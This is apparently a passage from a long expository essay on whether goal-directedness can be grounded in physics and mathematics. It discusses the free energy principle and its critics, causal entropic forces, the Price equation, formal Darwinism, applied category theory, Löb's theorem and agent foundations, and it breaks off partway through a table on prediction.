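dT/dt = −0.1(T − 20) + ω

In the long run, the tea's temperature follows a bell curve centred on 20 °C, and −0.1(T − 20) equals Γ times the slope of the logarithm of that curve. The tea therefore reduces its surprisal as step 3 requires. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies the principle to product design, treats the cup's wall, rim and handle as its Markov blanket.

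### Gaps in the derivation

The first difficulty is that "Markov blanket" has two meanings. In step 2, it means a restriction on which states can influence which. In later versions of the argument, it means that once we know the blanket's present state, the internal states give no further information about the external ones. Biehl and colleagues use four-variable systems to show that neither property implies the other.

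For example, imagine that two people in separate rooms are connected only by a radio station they both listen to. Knowing what the station is playing now does not make their thoughts independent, because both may remember the news from an hour ago. Similarly, internal and external states can both depend on the blanket's earlier states.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, checked how often the conditions hold in very simple systems, described by linear equations with noise and weak connections between the variables. The second kind of blanket appeared only for a narrow range of parameters. Step 4 also requires that the circulation R not cross the boundary, and *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) explicitly states a condition of this kind. In the linear systems, this condition forces the agent and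 its environment to affect each other symmetrically, which is unusual for living things. Biehl and colleagues prove that such a condition, together with step 2, stops the sensory states from directly influencing the internal states, so it is doubtful that the sensory states sense anything.

The last two steps also fail in general. Biehl and colleagues give examples in which no suitable belief q exists, so the free energy lemma is false as stated. Even where q exists, D need not be zero. If D makes no difference to the motion, it has the same value for nearby internal states, but that value could be large.

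Later versions attach the belief to the *most likely* internal state for a given blanket state, which avoids these counterexamples. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different proposal. One can calculate the most likely internal state from the blanket alone, so that state contains no information about the outside that the blanket lacks. It is therefore unclear why the beliefs should belong to the inside.

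Aguilera and colleagues found a further problem, which concerns averages. The argument uses the average motion of the system at a fixed blanket state, but that average can point the wrong way. Take an external state y and a blanket state b with

dy/dt = −y + 2b,  db/dt = −b − y,

plus equal noise in each. Without the noise, every path spirals in to zero. With it, y averages 0.2 at the moments when b equals 1, and its average rate of change at those moments is −0.2 + 2 = 1.8. This suggests that y is heading away from zero, when in fact the system tends to return there. The average misleads because it holds b fixed, although b is falling quickly at those moments.

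### The reply: a principle, and not a theory

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* that some of the points made by Biehl and colleagues "are correct and none confound" the principle. Others have relaxed the conditions. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites work in which the chance of finding a blanket approaches certainty as the number of variables grows. But these blankets are "soft", meaning that they may leak, and an index measures how far each is from perfect.

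The fullest reply is called *Bayesian mechanics*. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action. On their account, neither is an empirical theory, so no experiment could refute either one. Scientists use either principle to write equations for a particular system, and experiments can test those equations. The paper also describes minimising free energy under a given model as equivalent to maximising entropy under a corresponding constraint, which is a standard method in statistical physics.

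Ramstead and colleagues accept that the principle covers stones as well as people. They see this as a strength, because a theory that needed separate laws for minds or living things would suggest a special life force. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) defends the principle against the charge of confusing a scientist's model with the system itself. Ramstead and colleagues reply that the scientist models the system *as if* it carried a model of its surroundings.

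This seems a defensible position, but it gives up on deriving goals. A thrown ball obeys the principle of least action and has no goal. Least action also produces predictions only when combined with a formula for the energy, just as the free energy principle needs p*, which describes what the system usually does. A comment on *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* makes a similar argument using Hamiltonian mechanics, a general formulation of the laws of motion. Hamiltonian mechanics applies to stars, but it would be nonsense to call the burning of hydrogen a consequence of it, since that depends on particular facts about stars. Similarly, a principle that every living thing satisfies by definition can't determine whether an animal learns a model of its surroundings.

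What is usual can also differ from what is good for the system. *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents* uses three requirements for an agent: it must be a distinct individual, things must be able to go well or badly for it, and it must act on its environment in a way that the environment does not act on it. A blanket might meet the first requirement, but p* is a poor guide to what is good or bad for the system. An animal with a chronic disease spends most of its time ill, so illness is unsurprising, but few biologists would say that the animal aims to be ill.

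### Blankets around chemical spots

In October 2026, Pearson tested the blanket condition directly in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* by simulating two chemicals that form spots on a surface. The spots grow, split in two, compete for one of the chemicals and die, so they are good candidates for the simplest thing with a blanket.

From about 96,000 snapshots of individual spots, Pearson estimated how much the concentration inside a spot reveals about the concentration just outside it. The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. A perfect blanket would reduce the figure to zero:

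| What one already knows | Information about the outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of both chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

Knowing the flow makes the two sides *more* informative about each other, because the flow depends on the difference between them. For example, if you know that the difference is 3 and the inside is at 8, you can work out that the outside is at 5.

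A thicker blanket does work. When Pearson accounted for a band of surroundings about as wide as the spot's radius, the inside of the spot gave almost no further information about what lay beyond the band. But the same was true of empty patches between the spots, which needed only a thinner band. Any chemical that spreads by diffusion will produce blankets like these, so having one doesn't distinguish a spot as an organism.

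Pearson also calculated a free energy for each spot. It rose before the spot divided and fell afterwards, as one might hope in a lifelike system. A much cruder measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. Two chemical equations fully determine the spots, and neither contains a term for beliefs, so a free energy that rises and falls in this way is weak evidence of inference. The test is limited because Pearson's equations, unlike Friston's, have no noise, and because he looked only at summaries of each side at a single instant.

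The wider dispute over the principle continues. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* argues that it is unfalsifiable and presents ordinary feedback control under a new name. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) treats the criticisms as still under debate, but accepts that surprisal can equal a minimised free energy without the system performing any inference. Even *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), a doctoral thesis by one of Friston's collaborators, describes the principle as originally a physicist's intuition that still needed rigorous mathematics.

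*Active inference* is the idea that an agent predicts its future sensations and acts to make the predictions come true. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) derives a version of it from standard methods of approximate inference, without relying on the free energy principle. Kenny notes that the principle is meant to be so general that it does not specify the exact quantity an agent should minimise when it plans. Active inference models can make testable predictions about behaviour, but the modeller has to state what the agent expects to sense, and this expectation serves as the agent's goal.

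### Keeping options open

In 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a different physical source of goals in *Causal Entropic Forces*. Physicists already knew of forces that arise from entropy. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules can arrange themselves in more ways when it is slack. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced present arrangements with future paths:

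force at x = T ∇S(x, τ)

S(x, τ) is the entropy of the paths the system could follow from state x over the next τ seconds, and T sets the strength of the force. The system moves towards states from which it could follow more paths.

Suppose someone in a corridor of five squares can stay put or move to a neighbouring square at each step. There are five two-step paths from an end square, eight from the square next to it, and nine from the middle. If all paths from a square are equally likely, the entropy is the logarithm of their number, so the entropies are 1.61, 2.08 and 2.20. The force therefore pushes the person towards the middle.

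Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated richer cases. In one, a pole hung from a cart that could move sideways. Under the causal entropic force, the cart swung the pole up and balanced it, because an upright pole can easily reach many other positions. In another, a large disk represented an animal, and a small disk lay out of its reach inside a narrow tube. The large disk knocked a second small disk into the tube and freed the first, so it had more objects to move. The equation contains no instruction to balance a pole or use a tool, so these behaviors are real outputs, which is impressive for such a short formula.

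Many goals require closing off options. A salmon, for example, swims upriver, spawns and dies. A chess player who always maximised the number of possible continuations would avoid checkmate, since it ends the game. Chess players value mobility because it helps them win. More generally, keeping options open is probably a means to many goals rather than the goal itself.

The result also depends heavily on the walls, the form of the noise and the horizon τ, all of which the modeller chooses. If the corridor has no ends, every square has nine two-step paths and the force disappears. It also disappears among the middle three squares if τ is a single step, because each of them then has three options. The physicist Hilbert Kappen made a general version of this objection in a comment on the paper. If the noise is equally strong in every state and time runs in discrete steps, the path entropy is the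 same everywhere and there is no force.

Ordinary physics does not supply such a force either. A rubber band's pull comes from molecules colliding now, while a causal entropic force depends on what could happen later. In the simulations, a computer estimated that force by sampling possible futures. An agent that did the same would need a model of its world and a way to plan with it. The formula is better understood as a proposed goal for a planner, one that an engineer could put into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation.

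### The Price equation

Natural selection is a more promising source, since it has certainly produced systems with goals. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its fitness (the number of its offspring), and a bar marks an average. Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The last term covers any difference between parents and their offspring.

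Take two equally common types, with trait values 0 and 1 and fitnesses 1 and 2. The average trait is 0.5 and the average fitness is 1.5. The average of w × z is (1 × 0 + 2 × 1)/2 = 1, so the covariance is 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If offspring exactly resemble their parents, the last term is zero and

Δz̄ = 0.25/1.5 = 1/6

The average rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Counting gives the same answer, because for every offspring with trait 0 there are two with trait 1. If a tenth of the offspring of the second type revert to trait 0, the last term is (2 × −0.1)/2 = −0.1, and the change shrinks to 0.15/1.5 = 0.1.

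The Price equation holds for anything that leaves copies, including a chain of cafés whose more successful branches open new ones. It is this general because it follows from the definitions of an average and a covariance, so no observation could contradict it. Using it also requires new fitness values for every generation. If they stay at 1 and 2, the average next rises to 4/5, but if the second type did well only because it was rare, the average may rise less or even fall. So, unlike Newton's laws, the Price equation alone cannot predict a system's path from its starting state.

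*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses this generality to apply the equation to learning algorithms as well as natural selection, and presents the result as more transparent than the analogy with free energy. Applying the equation this way can show that two processes have the same form, but it does not determine what counts as doing well, which is fitness in natural selection and a score chosen by a programmer in a learning algorithm.

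Critics made a similar complaint about natural selection. If "fittest" only means "having the most offspring", then "survival of the fittest" is a tautology, and in 1974 the philosopher Karl Popper called the theory a "metaphysical research programme". *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) recounts the standard reply, which defines fitness as a propensity to reproduce that depends on the organism's structure and surroundings. A biologist could then use the thickness of hares' coats to predict which hares will leave more young after a cold winter, and the prediction could turn out wrong. The free energy principle would similarly need a way to predict from a system's structure which states it will keep to, before anyone observes it doing so.

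### Grafen's maximising organism

Biologists often write as if an organism were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen set out to prove that this way of talking is legitimate, in a programme he called *formal Darwinism*. On one side he put the Price equation, applied to gene frequencies. On the other he put an optimisation problem, in which an organism has a set of possible behaviours and a quantity to maximise. He then proved links between the two sides, roughly as follows:

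- If every organism achieves the maximum, gene frequencies have no tendency to change, and no possible mutant would spread.
- If all organisms fall short by the same amount, gene frequencies still have no tendency to change, but a better mutant could spread.
- If some come closer to the maximum than others, the expected change in a gene's frequency is proportional to its covariance with how well its carriers do.
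- If gene frequencies have no tendency to change and no possible mutant would spread, every organism achieves the maximum.

These links are the closest anyone has come to deriving a goal from a process that has none. But the philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte objected in 2014 that the links hold even if genetics prevents organisms from ever being well designed. The links therefore can't justify assuming that selection will produce well-adapted behaviour.

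Sickle-cell disease is the standard example of such a constraint. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do better than people with none, and people with two copies become seriously ill. Suppose the relative fitnesses are 1 for one copy, 0.8 for none and 0.2 for two. The sickle-cell gene then settles at a frequency of 20 per cent, where both versions of the gene have the same average fitness. Selection no longer changes the frequency, but 64 per cent of people have no copies and 4 per cent have two. Only the 32 per cent with one copy have the best available combination, and not all of their children will inherit it.

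Grafen's last link still holds, because a mutant gene that gave everyone the benefit of a single copy would spread. His theorem establishes that organisms would be optimal once all such mutants had had the chance to spread. It doesn't establish that the mutants will ever arise, which matters more to a biologist who wants to predict what animals do.

The population geneticist Warren Ewens objected more broadly that natural selection does not, in general, maximise fitness. One simple reason is competition between organisms. Suppose that among short neighbours, a short tree leaves 3 seedlings and a tall tree leaves 4. Among tall neighbours, a short tree leaves 1 and a tall tree leaves 2. Growing tall is always better for the individual tree, so tall trees take over, and the average number of seedlings falls from 3 to 2. Selection has lowered average fitness, even though each tree does the best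 it can given the others. To describe such cases, we have to model the maximising organism as a player in a game.

### What comes out that was not put in

The equations differ most in how much they return beyond what the modeller supplies:

| Starting point | Supplied by the modeller | Additional result |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy principle | The blanket and the usual states | None about which goals a system has |
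| Causal entropic force | Possible moves, noise, horizon | Balancing a pole, using a tool |
| Price equation | Traits, fitnesses and inheritance | The next average, by arithmetic |
| Maximising organism | Possible behaviours, who competes with whom | Behaviour that nobody had yet measured |

The last row has the best evidence. In 1967 the biologist W. D. Hamilton considered insects whose young mate with each other where they hatch, before the daughters fly off. If a single mother lays eggs at a site, additional sons only compete with their brothers, so she should produce just enough sons to fertilise her daughters. If n mothers share the site, her sons can also mate with other mothers' daughters. In the simplest version of the model, the best proportion of sons is

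(n − 1)/(2n)

The predicted share of sons is 25 per cent for two mothers, 45 per cent for ten, and close to 50 per cent for a large group. Biologists have since found that females of several parasitic wasp species lay mostly daughters when alone and a larger share of sons when other females are present.

Hamilton derived the wasps' goal from the way genes spread, which is the same for every species, rather than choosing it to fit their sex ratios. This gives natural selection an advantage over cost functions and utility functions. But natural selection applies only to things that reproduce, and the organism may not pursue the goal it supplies. A wasp responds to signs of other females, such as their scent or their eggs, and if an experimenter fakes those signs, it may produce the wrong proportion of sons.

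## Would the foundation need advanced mathematics?

Hamilton's formula for the wasps uses only school algebra. Barbier and the commenter on his 2022 post disagreed about whether the rest of a theory of goals would need more advanced mathematics.

### The 2022 exchange

The commenter doubted that a theory of goals was missing purely by accident. People had found parts of it, such as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but the commenter thought nobody could have found the rest in the 1950s because most of the relevant mathematics was too undeveloped. The commenter cited Andrew Critch's work on the boundaries between agents and their surroundings as an example of recent progress.

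Barbier said he would place the accident in the 17th century, when the theory of mechanics was about as advanced as the theory of agency is now. He felt goals and values need "only math as new as differential calculus was at the time". He thought some useful pieces already existed, including the calculus of variations (the mathematics behind least action) and John Baez's work on "black-boxing" with category theory, but researchers seemed to have produced them more by chance than by concerted effort.

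The commenter then argued the other side, using category theory as the example. It grew out of algebraic topology, the study of shapes through algebra, which was already very technical. One could imagine the 19th-century algebraist Évariste Galois inventing category theory, but the commenter thought that, unlike calculus, it needed long development away from direct applications. Black-boxing relies on even newer ideas and is only a small part of a larger body of work that is still unfinished. The commenter was optimistic about this work in the long run and wanted a more directed search for the mathematics of agents, but suspected that many of the ingredients would come from people with other aims.

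Barbier agreed that practical benefits from category theory were far off, but still wondered whether deep metamathematics was a detour. He was less confident that it was in his original post, since he expected the new tools to involve some metamathematics well beyond his own abilities.

The commenter's dates are open to question. By 1955 researchers had the theory of feedback, expected utility, Bellman's principle and the beginnings of category theory. But *A Compositional Framework for Passive Linear Networks* (Baez and Fong, 2015) traces category theory to the late 1940s and its precise link with diagrams of physical processes mainly to the 1980s, which supports the commenter on black-boxing. Category theory also met a practical need, though one inside mathematics. Mathematicians had accumulated many ways of turning one kind of thing into another, and according to *Category Theory* (Baez,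 2024), an archived online discussion, they invented the theory to decide when two of these were "essentially the same".

### Calculus before its foundations

Barbier's comparison with calculus is useful because people used calculus for a long time before anyone could justify it. To find how fast x² grows, a 17th-century mathematician would let x increase by a tiny amount h and divide the change in x² by h:

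((x + h)² − x²) / h = 2x + h

Dropping the h leaves the right answer, 2x. In 1734 the philosopher George Berkeley objected that h can't be zero when you divide by it, but has to be zero when you drop it. He was right, and the mathematicians of the time had no good reply.

Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave calculus a better basis in 1821, and Karl Weierstrass made it exact later in the century. In their version, h is never zero. Instead, the ratio stays within any given tolerance of 2x once h is small enough. For a tolerance of 0.01, any h smaller than 0.01 will do.

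Leibniz had published his calculus in 1684, 137 years before Cauchy's book. In between, calculus produced impressive predictions. For example, in 1758 Alexis Clairaut calculated that Halley's comet would pass closest to the sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and it did so on 13 March.

The lack of foundations began to cause trouble when people used calculus on stranger objects, such as the infinite sums of waves that Joseph Fourier used to represent functions in his study of heat. Cauchy's 1821 book included a supposed proof that a convergent sum of continuous functions is always continuous, but in 1826 Niels Abel pointed out that some sums of waves are exceptions. Engineers working with ordinary curves could ignore these problems. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson used modern logic to make infinitely small numbers rigorous too, so the same simple methods now have two different foundations.

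So Barbier could be right about the methods, and the commenter about the foundation. But this history doesn't show that a theory of goals has a simple core. Early users of calculus had a method that kept giving correct answers, and they argued about why it worked. Bellman's equation is a similar method for systems whose goal someone has already written down. For the roles of hearts and words, we don't yet have a successful method that needs a foundation.

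### Black-boxing a circuit

A *category* consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y followed by an arrow from Y to Z makes an arrow from X to Z, and every object has an arrow to itself that does nothing. Baez and Fong build a category of electrical circuits in which the objects are sets of terminals and the arrows are circuits. To follow one arrow with another, you solder the outputs of the first circuit to the inputs of the second.

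Black-boxing a circuit means forgetting what is inside and keeping only the relation it imposes between the voltages and currents at its terminals. For a 1-ohm resistor with voltage V across it and current i through it, this relation is V = i. If we join two of them end to end, the same current flows through both and the voltages add up:

V = i + i = 2i

This is also the relation for a single 2-ohm resistor, so the two circuits have the same black box. Baez and Fong prove that black-boxing the parts of a circuit and then combining the results gives the same answer as combining the parts and then black-boxing the whole. Their proof covers every circuit in their category, including circuits with coils and capacitors. Mathematicians call a translation that respects composition in this way a *functor*.

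Their calculation relies on a principle that looks purposeful. If 2 volts are applied across the pair of 1-ohm resistors, and m is the voltage at the point between them, measured from the lower end, the resistors turn m² + (2 − m)² watts into heat. This is lowest when m is 1, which is the voltage the circuit settles at. Any circuit of such resistors minimises the power it turns into heat, given the voltages at its terminals. As with least action, this can be explained without assuming that the circuit has a goal.

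Advanced mathematics enters when circuits include ideal wires. The formula for power divides by the resistance, which is zero for an ideal wire, so the formula doesn't work there. But the voltage and current are still related, because each is the same at both ends of the wire. Baez and Fong therefore work with relations, and describe the possible ones using symplectic geometry, the geometry behind classical mechanics. *Circuits, Bond Graphs, and Signal-Flow Diagrams* (2018) explains that for circuits made only of wires, all that matters is which terminals are connected. An engineer could analyse any one of these circuits without the general theory, which is needed to prove something about all of them.

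This generality helps translate between fields. Baez and Fong list matching quantities, so that voltage in electronics corresponds to force in mechanics, pressure in hydraulics, temperature in thermodynamics and chemical potential in chemistry. *Open Markov Processes and Reaction Networks* (2017) extends black-boxing to systems that hop at random between states, provided that at equilibrium traffic between any two states is equal in both directions. The method converts the probabilities and flows at the inputs into voltages and currents, feeds them into a circuit of resistors, and converts the output back. Barbier wants this kind of translation for roles.

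Black-boxing doesn't yet provide it, because Baez and Fong's theorem goes from the parts to the whole, and telism goes in the opposite direction. One can sometimes run the calculation backwards. If two resistors in series have to behave like a single 5-ohm resistor and one is 3 ohms, the other must behave like 2 ohms, however someone builds it. But this requires knowing everything else in the circuit.

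The black box is also too strict as a definition of a role. Two components have the same black box only if swapping one for the other would never change the behaviour at the terminals of any circuit. A heart and a steady mechanical pump can both keep a patient alive, but they have different black boxes because only the heart beats. For goals, the black box may be too coarse. Fong's *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems* (2016) explains that the functor is meant to treat all circuits with the same external behaviour as the same and make their insides inaccessible. Black-boxing the trolley and the leaking tank in this way would remove everything that distinguishes the trolley's controller, which has a goal, from the hole in the tank.

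### Messages in both directions

*Categorical cybernetics* applies similar methods to systems that act and respond to correction. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) describes processes that interact in both directions with an environment and with a controller. The basic component, an *optic*, has a forward pass and a backward pass. A parametrised optic also has settings, which the controller can change.

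For example, suppose one unit of a neural network multiplies its input by a weight of 0.5. On the forward pass it receives 2 and outputs 1, but the correct output in the training example is 3. On the backward pass, the standard training method (with a learning rate of 0.1) raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and sends back 3 as a better input than 2. The previous unit uses that 3 as the target for its own output, and this repeats back to the first unit.

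The backward message turns a requirement on the output of the whole network into a separate requirement on each unit, much as the limit on a factory's steel becomes a price for each workshop. This is close to what Barbier asks for, but the method doesn't find the parts, because the engineer has already decided what the units are and how they connect.

In a game, the backward pass carries payoffs to the players. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* combines parametrised optics with selection functions, which pick out a player's acceptable choices, to build large games from small ones. *Backprop as Functor* (2017) starts from lenses, which computer scientists use to edit an extract from a database and write the changes back, and shows how closely they are related to learners and games. A lens is a learner with no parameters to adjust, and a learner is a game that satisfies a certain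 condition on best responses. *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) extends the framework to systems that interact with their environment repeatedly, as a learning agent does.

These correspondences are exact and were hardly obvious in advance, but they explain little about whether a learner succeeds. *Backprop as Functor* does not require a learner to approach the right answer, however many examples it gets. A unit that ignored every correction would still count as a learner. The framework describes how corrections could travel through a system, but a theory of goals must also distinguish systems that use corrections from those that don't.

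### Why context might need a non-Cartesian category

Baez's work comparing physics with logic, and Samson Abramsky and Bob Coecke's work on quantum theory, convinced Barbier that context and meaning require something like "not being in a Cartesian category". In a Cartesian category, the states of two things determine the state of the pair. For example, the position of a pair of chess pieces is given by the square each piece is on.

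The state of a pair can include something that neither part has by itself. Suppose a machine always lays two coins the same way up, both heads or both tails, with equal probability. Each coin shows heads half the time, just as it would if the two were tossed independently. But independent coins would disagree half the time, and the machine's coins never do, so describing each coin separately leaves out the correlation between them. Entangled particles are the famous quantum example, but ordinary probability is already non-Cartesian in this sense.

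This interests Barbier because meaning disappears when one takes a text away from its reader, as the match between the coins does when one looks at a single coin. The commenter asked whether he meant *monoidal* categories, a wider class in which one can put things side by side but the state of the pair need not split up. This class includes Cartesian categories, so only the non-Cartesian ones matter to Barbier. He also thought that quantum theory was only one step away from the most Cartesian physics, and that a theory of context might have to start from the opposite extreme to find a different kind of simplicity, but he gave no example of that extreme. The coins suggest that at least the first step doesn't need advanced mathematics.

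### An agent inside its world

Agent foundations researchers use more advanced mathematics for a different reason. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent outside its world, like AIXI, can represent every possible version of that world and never has to reason about itself.

A real agent is smaller than the world that contains it. If an agent has 2 bits of memory and is part of a 5-bit world, it has 4 possible states and the world has 32, so at least one of the agent's states must correspond to 8 or more states of the world. By itself this is manageable, because an agent can leave out details that don't affect its task, as a map does.

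Self-prediction causes more trouble. Suppose an agent always predicts its next action and then does the opposite. If it predicts "left", it goes right, so the prediction is wrong. Such an agent can't correctly predict its own next action, however good its predictor is.

Agents that rely on proofs meet a subtler difficulty, which comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "T proves P". Löb's theorem is:

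If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

One might expect a sensible theory to endorse "if I can prove P, then P is true" for every P. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements it can already prove. The proof is short if one accepts Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves □P → P. Add "not P" to T as an extra assumption.
2. The enlarged theory proves that □P is false, so it proves that T does not prove P.
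3. If T does not prove P, then adding "not P" to T can't lead to a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged theory must be inconsistent. Adding "not P" to T therefore does lead to a contradiction, which means that T proves P.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 how this affects an agent that wants to build a successor. Suppose the agent acts only if T proves the action safe, and its successor will follow the same rule. To approve the successor, the agent must get from "T proves this action safe" to "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T allows that step only for actions it already proves safe. The agent would have to check each of the successor's actions in advance, so it couldn't rely on the successor to handle situations it hadn't foreseen.

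The agent could reason in a stronger theory, T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses the stronger theory. Each generation would therefore have to use a weaker theory than the one before. An agent that began with a hundred such principles, each added to the theory before it, would have none left after a hundred generations.

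Löb's theorem can also help agents. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate. Both will cooperate, though it may seem that they would wait for each other forever. To see why, let P be "both cooperate". If there is a proof of P, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and both will cooperate. So T proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem T proves P. Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues built a theory of such programs on this argument in 2014.

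The obstacle affects only agents that require proof, which brains and trained networks don't. People trust their future selves without proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues constructed logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and learns to rely on its own later estimates, though it is far too slow for practical use. An explanation of thermostats and hearts could leave out self-reference, so only part of the theory would need advanced mathematics for this reason.

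### Infra-Bayesianism

The usual learning guarantees for Bayesian agents also require the true world to be among their hypotheses, but an agent that is only a small part of its world can't store a complete hypothesis about it. Since 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have worked on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory in which a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst-case result over that set.

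A standard urn puzzle shows what they had to add. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins. Otherwise the agent learns that it isn't yellow and has to bet on red or black.

Before the draw, planning to bet on black is better. That plan wins on black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 60/90. Planning to bet on red wins on red or yellow, which has a probability of only 30/90 if there are no yellow balls. The agent then hears that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every distribution in its set, the chance of black could be as low as zero, while the chance of red is at least a third. So it switches to red, abandoning its best plan even though that plan already allowed for this news.

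Infra-Bayesian agents avoid this by attaching a number to each distribution, which records what they stood to gain in the cases that didn't happen. If the urn has Y yellow balls, that number is Y/90, and the two bets compare as follows:

| Bet after hearing "not yellow" | Score with Y yellow balls | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Black | (60 − Y)/90 + Y/90 | 60/90 |
| Red | 30/90 + Y/90 | 30/90 |

The agent sticks with black. Kosoy and Appel proved that updating this way always agrees with the best plan made at the start. A critic could object that winnings from a yellow ball shouldn't matter to someone who knows the ball isn't yellow. The theory lets them matter in exchange for consistency over time.

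In 2025 Appel and Kosoy also proved limits on how much such an agent loses while it learns, even when an opponent chooses among the outcomes a hypothesis leaves open. They did not address how long the calculations would take. The modeller still has to supply the hypotheses and the goal. If a hypothesis leaves so much open that every action could end in disaster, preparing for the worst case gives no guidance.

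### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames*, also from 2020, concern the boundary between agent and world. (The name refers to Descartes's division between mind and world.) A frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell. Take someone deciding about a coat:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
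| Always wear it | coat, rain | coat, dry |
| Never wear it | no coat, rain | no coat, dry |
| Wear it only in rain | coat, rain | no coat, dry |
| Wear it only when dry | no coat, rain | coat, dry |

The agent *controls* a fact if one row makes it true in every column and another makes it false in every column. The agent *observes* a fact if, for any two rows, there is a row that matches the first whenever the fact is true and the second whenever it is false. This agent controls whether it wears the coat and observes whether it is raining.

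Garrabrant proved, using only the table, that an agent can't both observe and control the same fact. If it could both observe and control whether it wears the coat, one of its rows would have to be "wear the coat if I don't wear it, and don't wear it if I do", and no world fits in that row. This is the same contradiction as the self-predicting agent's.

Frames also partly answer the complaint that agency has no rule for converting between descriptions. Leaving out details never removes an observation and can add one. For example, suppose we also record whether the agent looked out of the window. "Wear it only in rain" now leads to worlds in which the agent looked, and "always wear it" to worlds in which the agent didn't. The two rows no longer match when it rains, so by the strict definition the agent doesn't observe the rain. If we leave out whether the agent looked, the rows match again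 and the agent does observe the rain.

Garrabrant uses category theory for harder problems, such as working out when two tables describe the same situation and how two agents combine into one. But a frame describes only what an agent could bring about, not what it prefers, so somebody still has to add the goal.

### Organising and predicting

In 2021 the Topos Institute, which researches applied category theory, held a summit with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where much of agent foundations began. One problem listed in the account of the summit was that ideas such as agency, intelligence and control had "not yet been abstracted well mathematically". *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (2026), Topos's page about a column in *Quanta* magazine, quotes the columnist Natalie Wolchover, who sees promise in the field but says time will tell whether the approach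 will help.

Some of the mathematics is already in use. In *Category Theory* (Baez and Downes, 2024), a later discussion in the same archive, Baez says his category theory became truly applied when people began using it to write software for tasks that affect non-mathematicians. One such program, ModelCollab, helps people build models of epidemics. It is a real success for the idea of composing large models from small ones. However, these are forward models, like those in physics, and people can use them without identifying a goal.

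So far, category theory has mostly helped to organise ideas about goals. It has put lenses, learners and games into one sequence, and given a precise meaning to replacing a component. This can be useful because a shared structure lets people reuse results, as engineers did when they studied a car's suspension with an electrical circuit. Löb's theorem has also led to a surprising prediction, that the two suspicious programs will cooperate, but those programs were written for the purpose. None of these tools seems to have produced a prediction about an animal or a trained network that researchers then checked by measurement, as they did with the wasps.

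*We are confused about agency*, an essay on the culture of agent foundations, argues that existing fields such as probability theory, economics and game theory probably already contain enough to explain most of the necessary concepts, a possibility that neither Barbier nor the commenter raised. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that the best current explanation of agency can't be compressed into anything very short. If so, the explanation's length and variety are the obstacle to a compact theory, and deeper mathematics might not help.

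One critic in that discussion answers with the history of biology. After Linnaeus classified species in the 18th century, a biologist might have thought the confusion was over, but the theory of evolution was still to come. The comparison applies to category theory too. Darwin later used the way species fall into groups within groups as evidence for common descent, so a good classification can help someone find a theory. But finding that theory took another century and much new evidence.

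## Can it be proved that no simple theory exists?

Failing to find a theory for decades doesn't show that none exists, but mathematicians have proved that some problems have no solution. People tried for about two thousand years to divide any angle into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method exists. Several researchers have made similar arguments about prediction, evolution and agency. If one of these arguments applies to goals, Barbier's search cannot succeed.

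### A sequence for every predictor

The most exact result concerns prediction, which any goal-directed system needs in order to plan ahead. Solomonoff induction is a short and very general method of prediction, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a computable method could be as short and as general.

In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that reads a string of zeros and ones and guesses the next digit. It can use unlimited time and memory, and it learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

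Even so, every predictor fails completely on some sequence. To construct one, run the predictor and write down the opposite of each guess. Suppose the predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie:

| Digits so far | Guess | Next digit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

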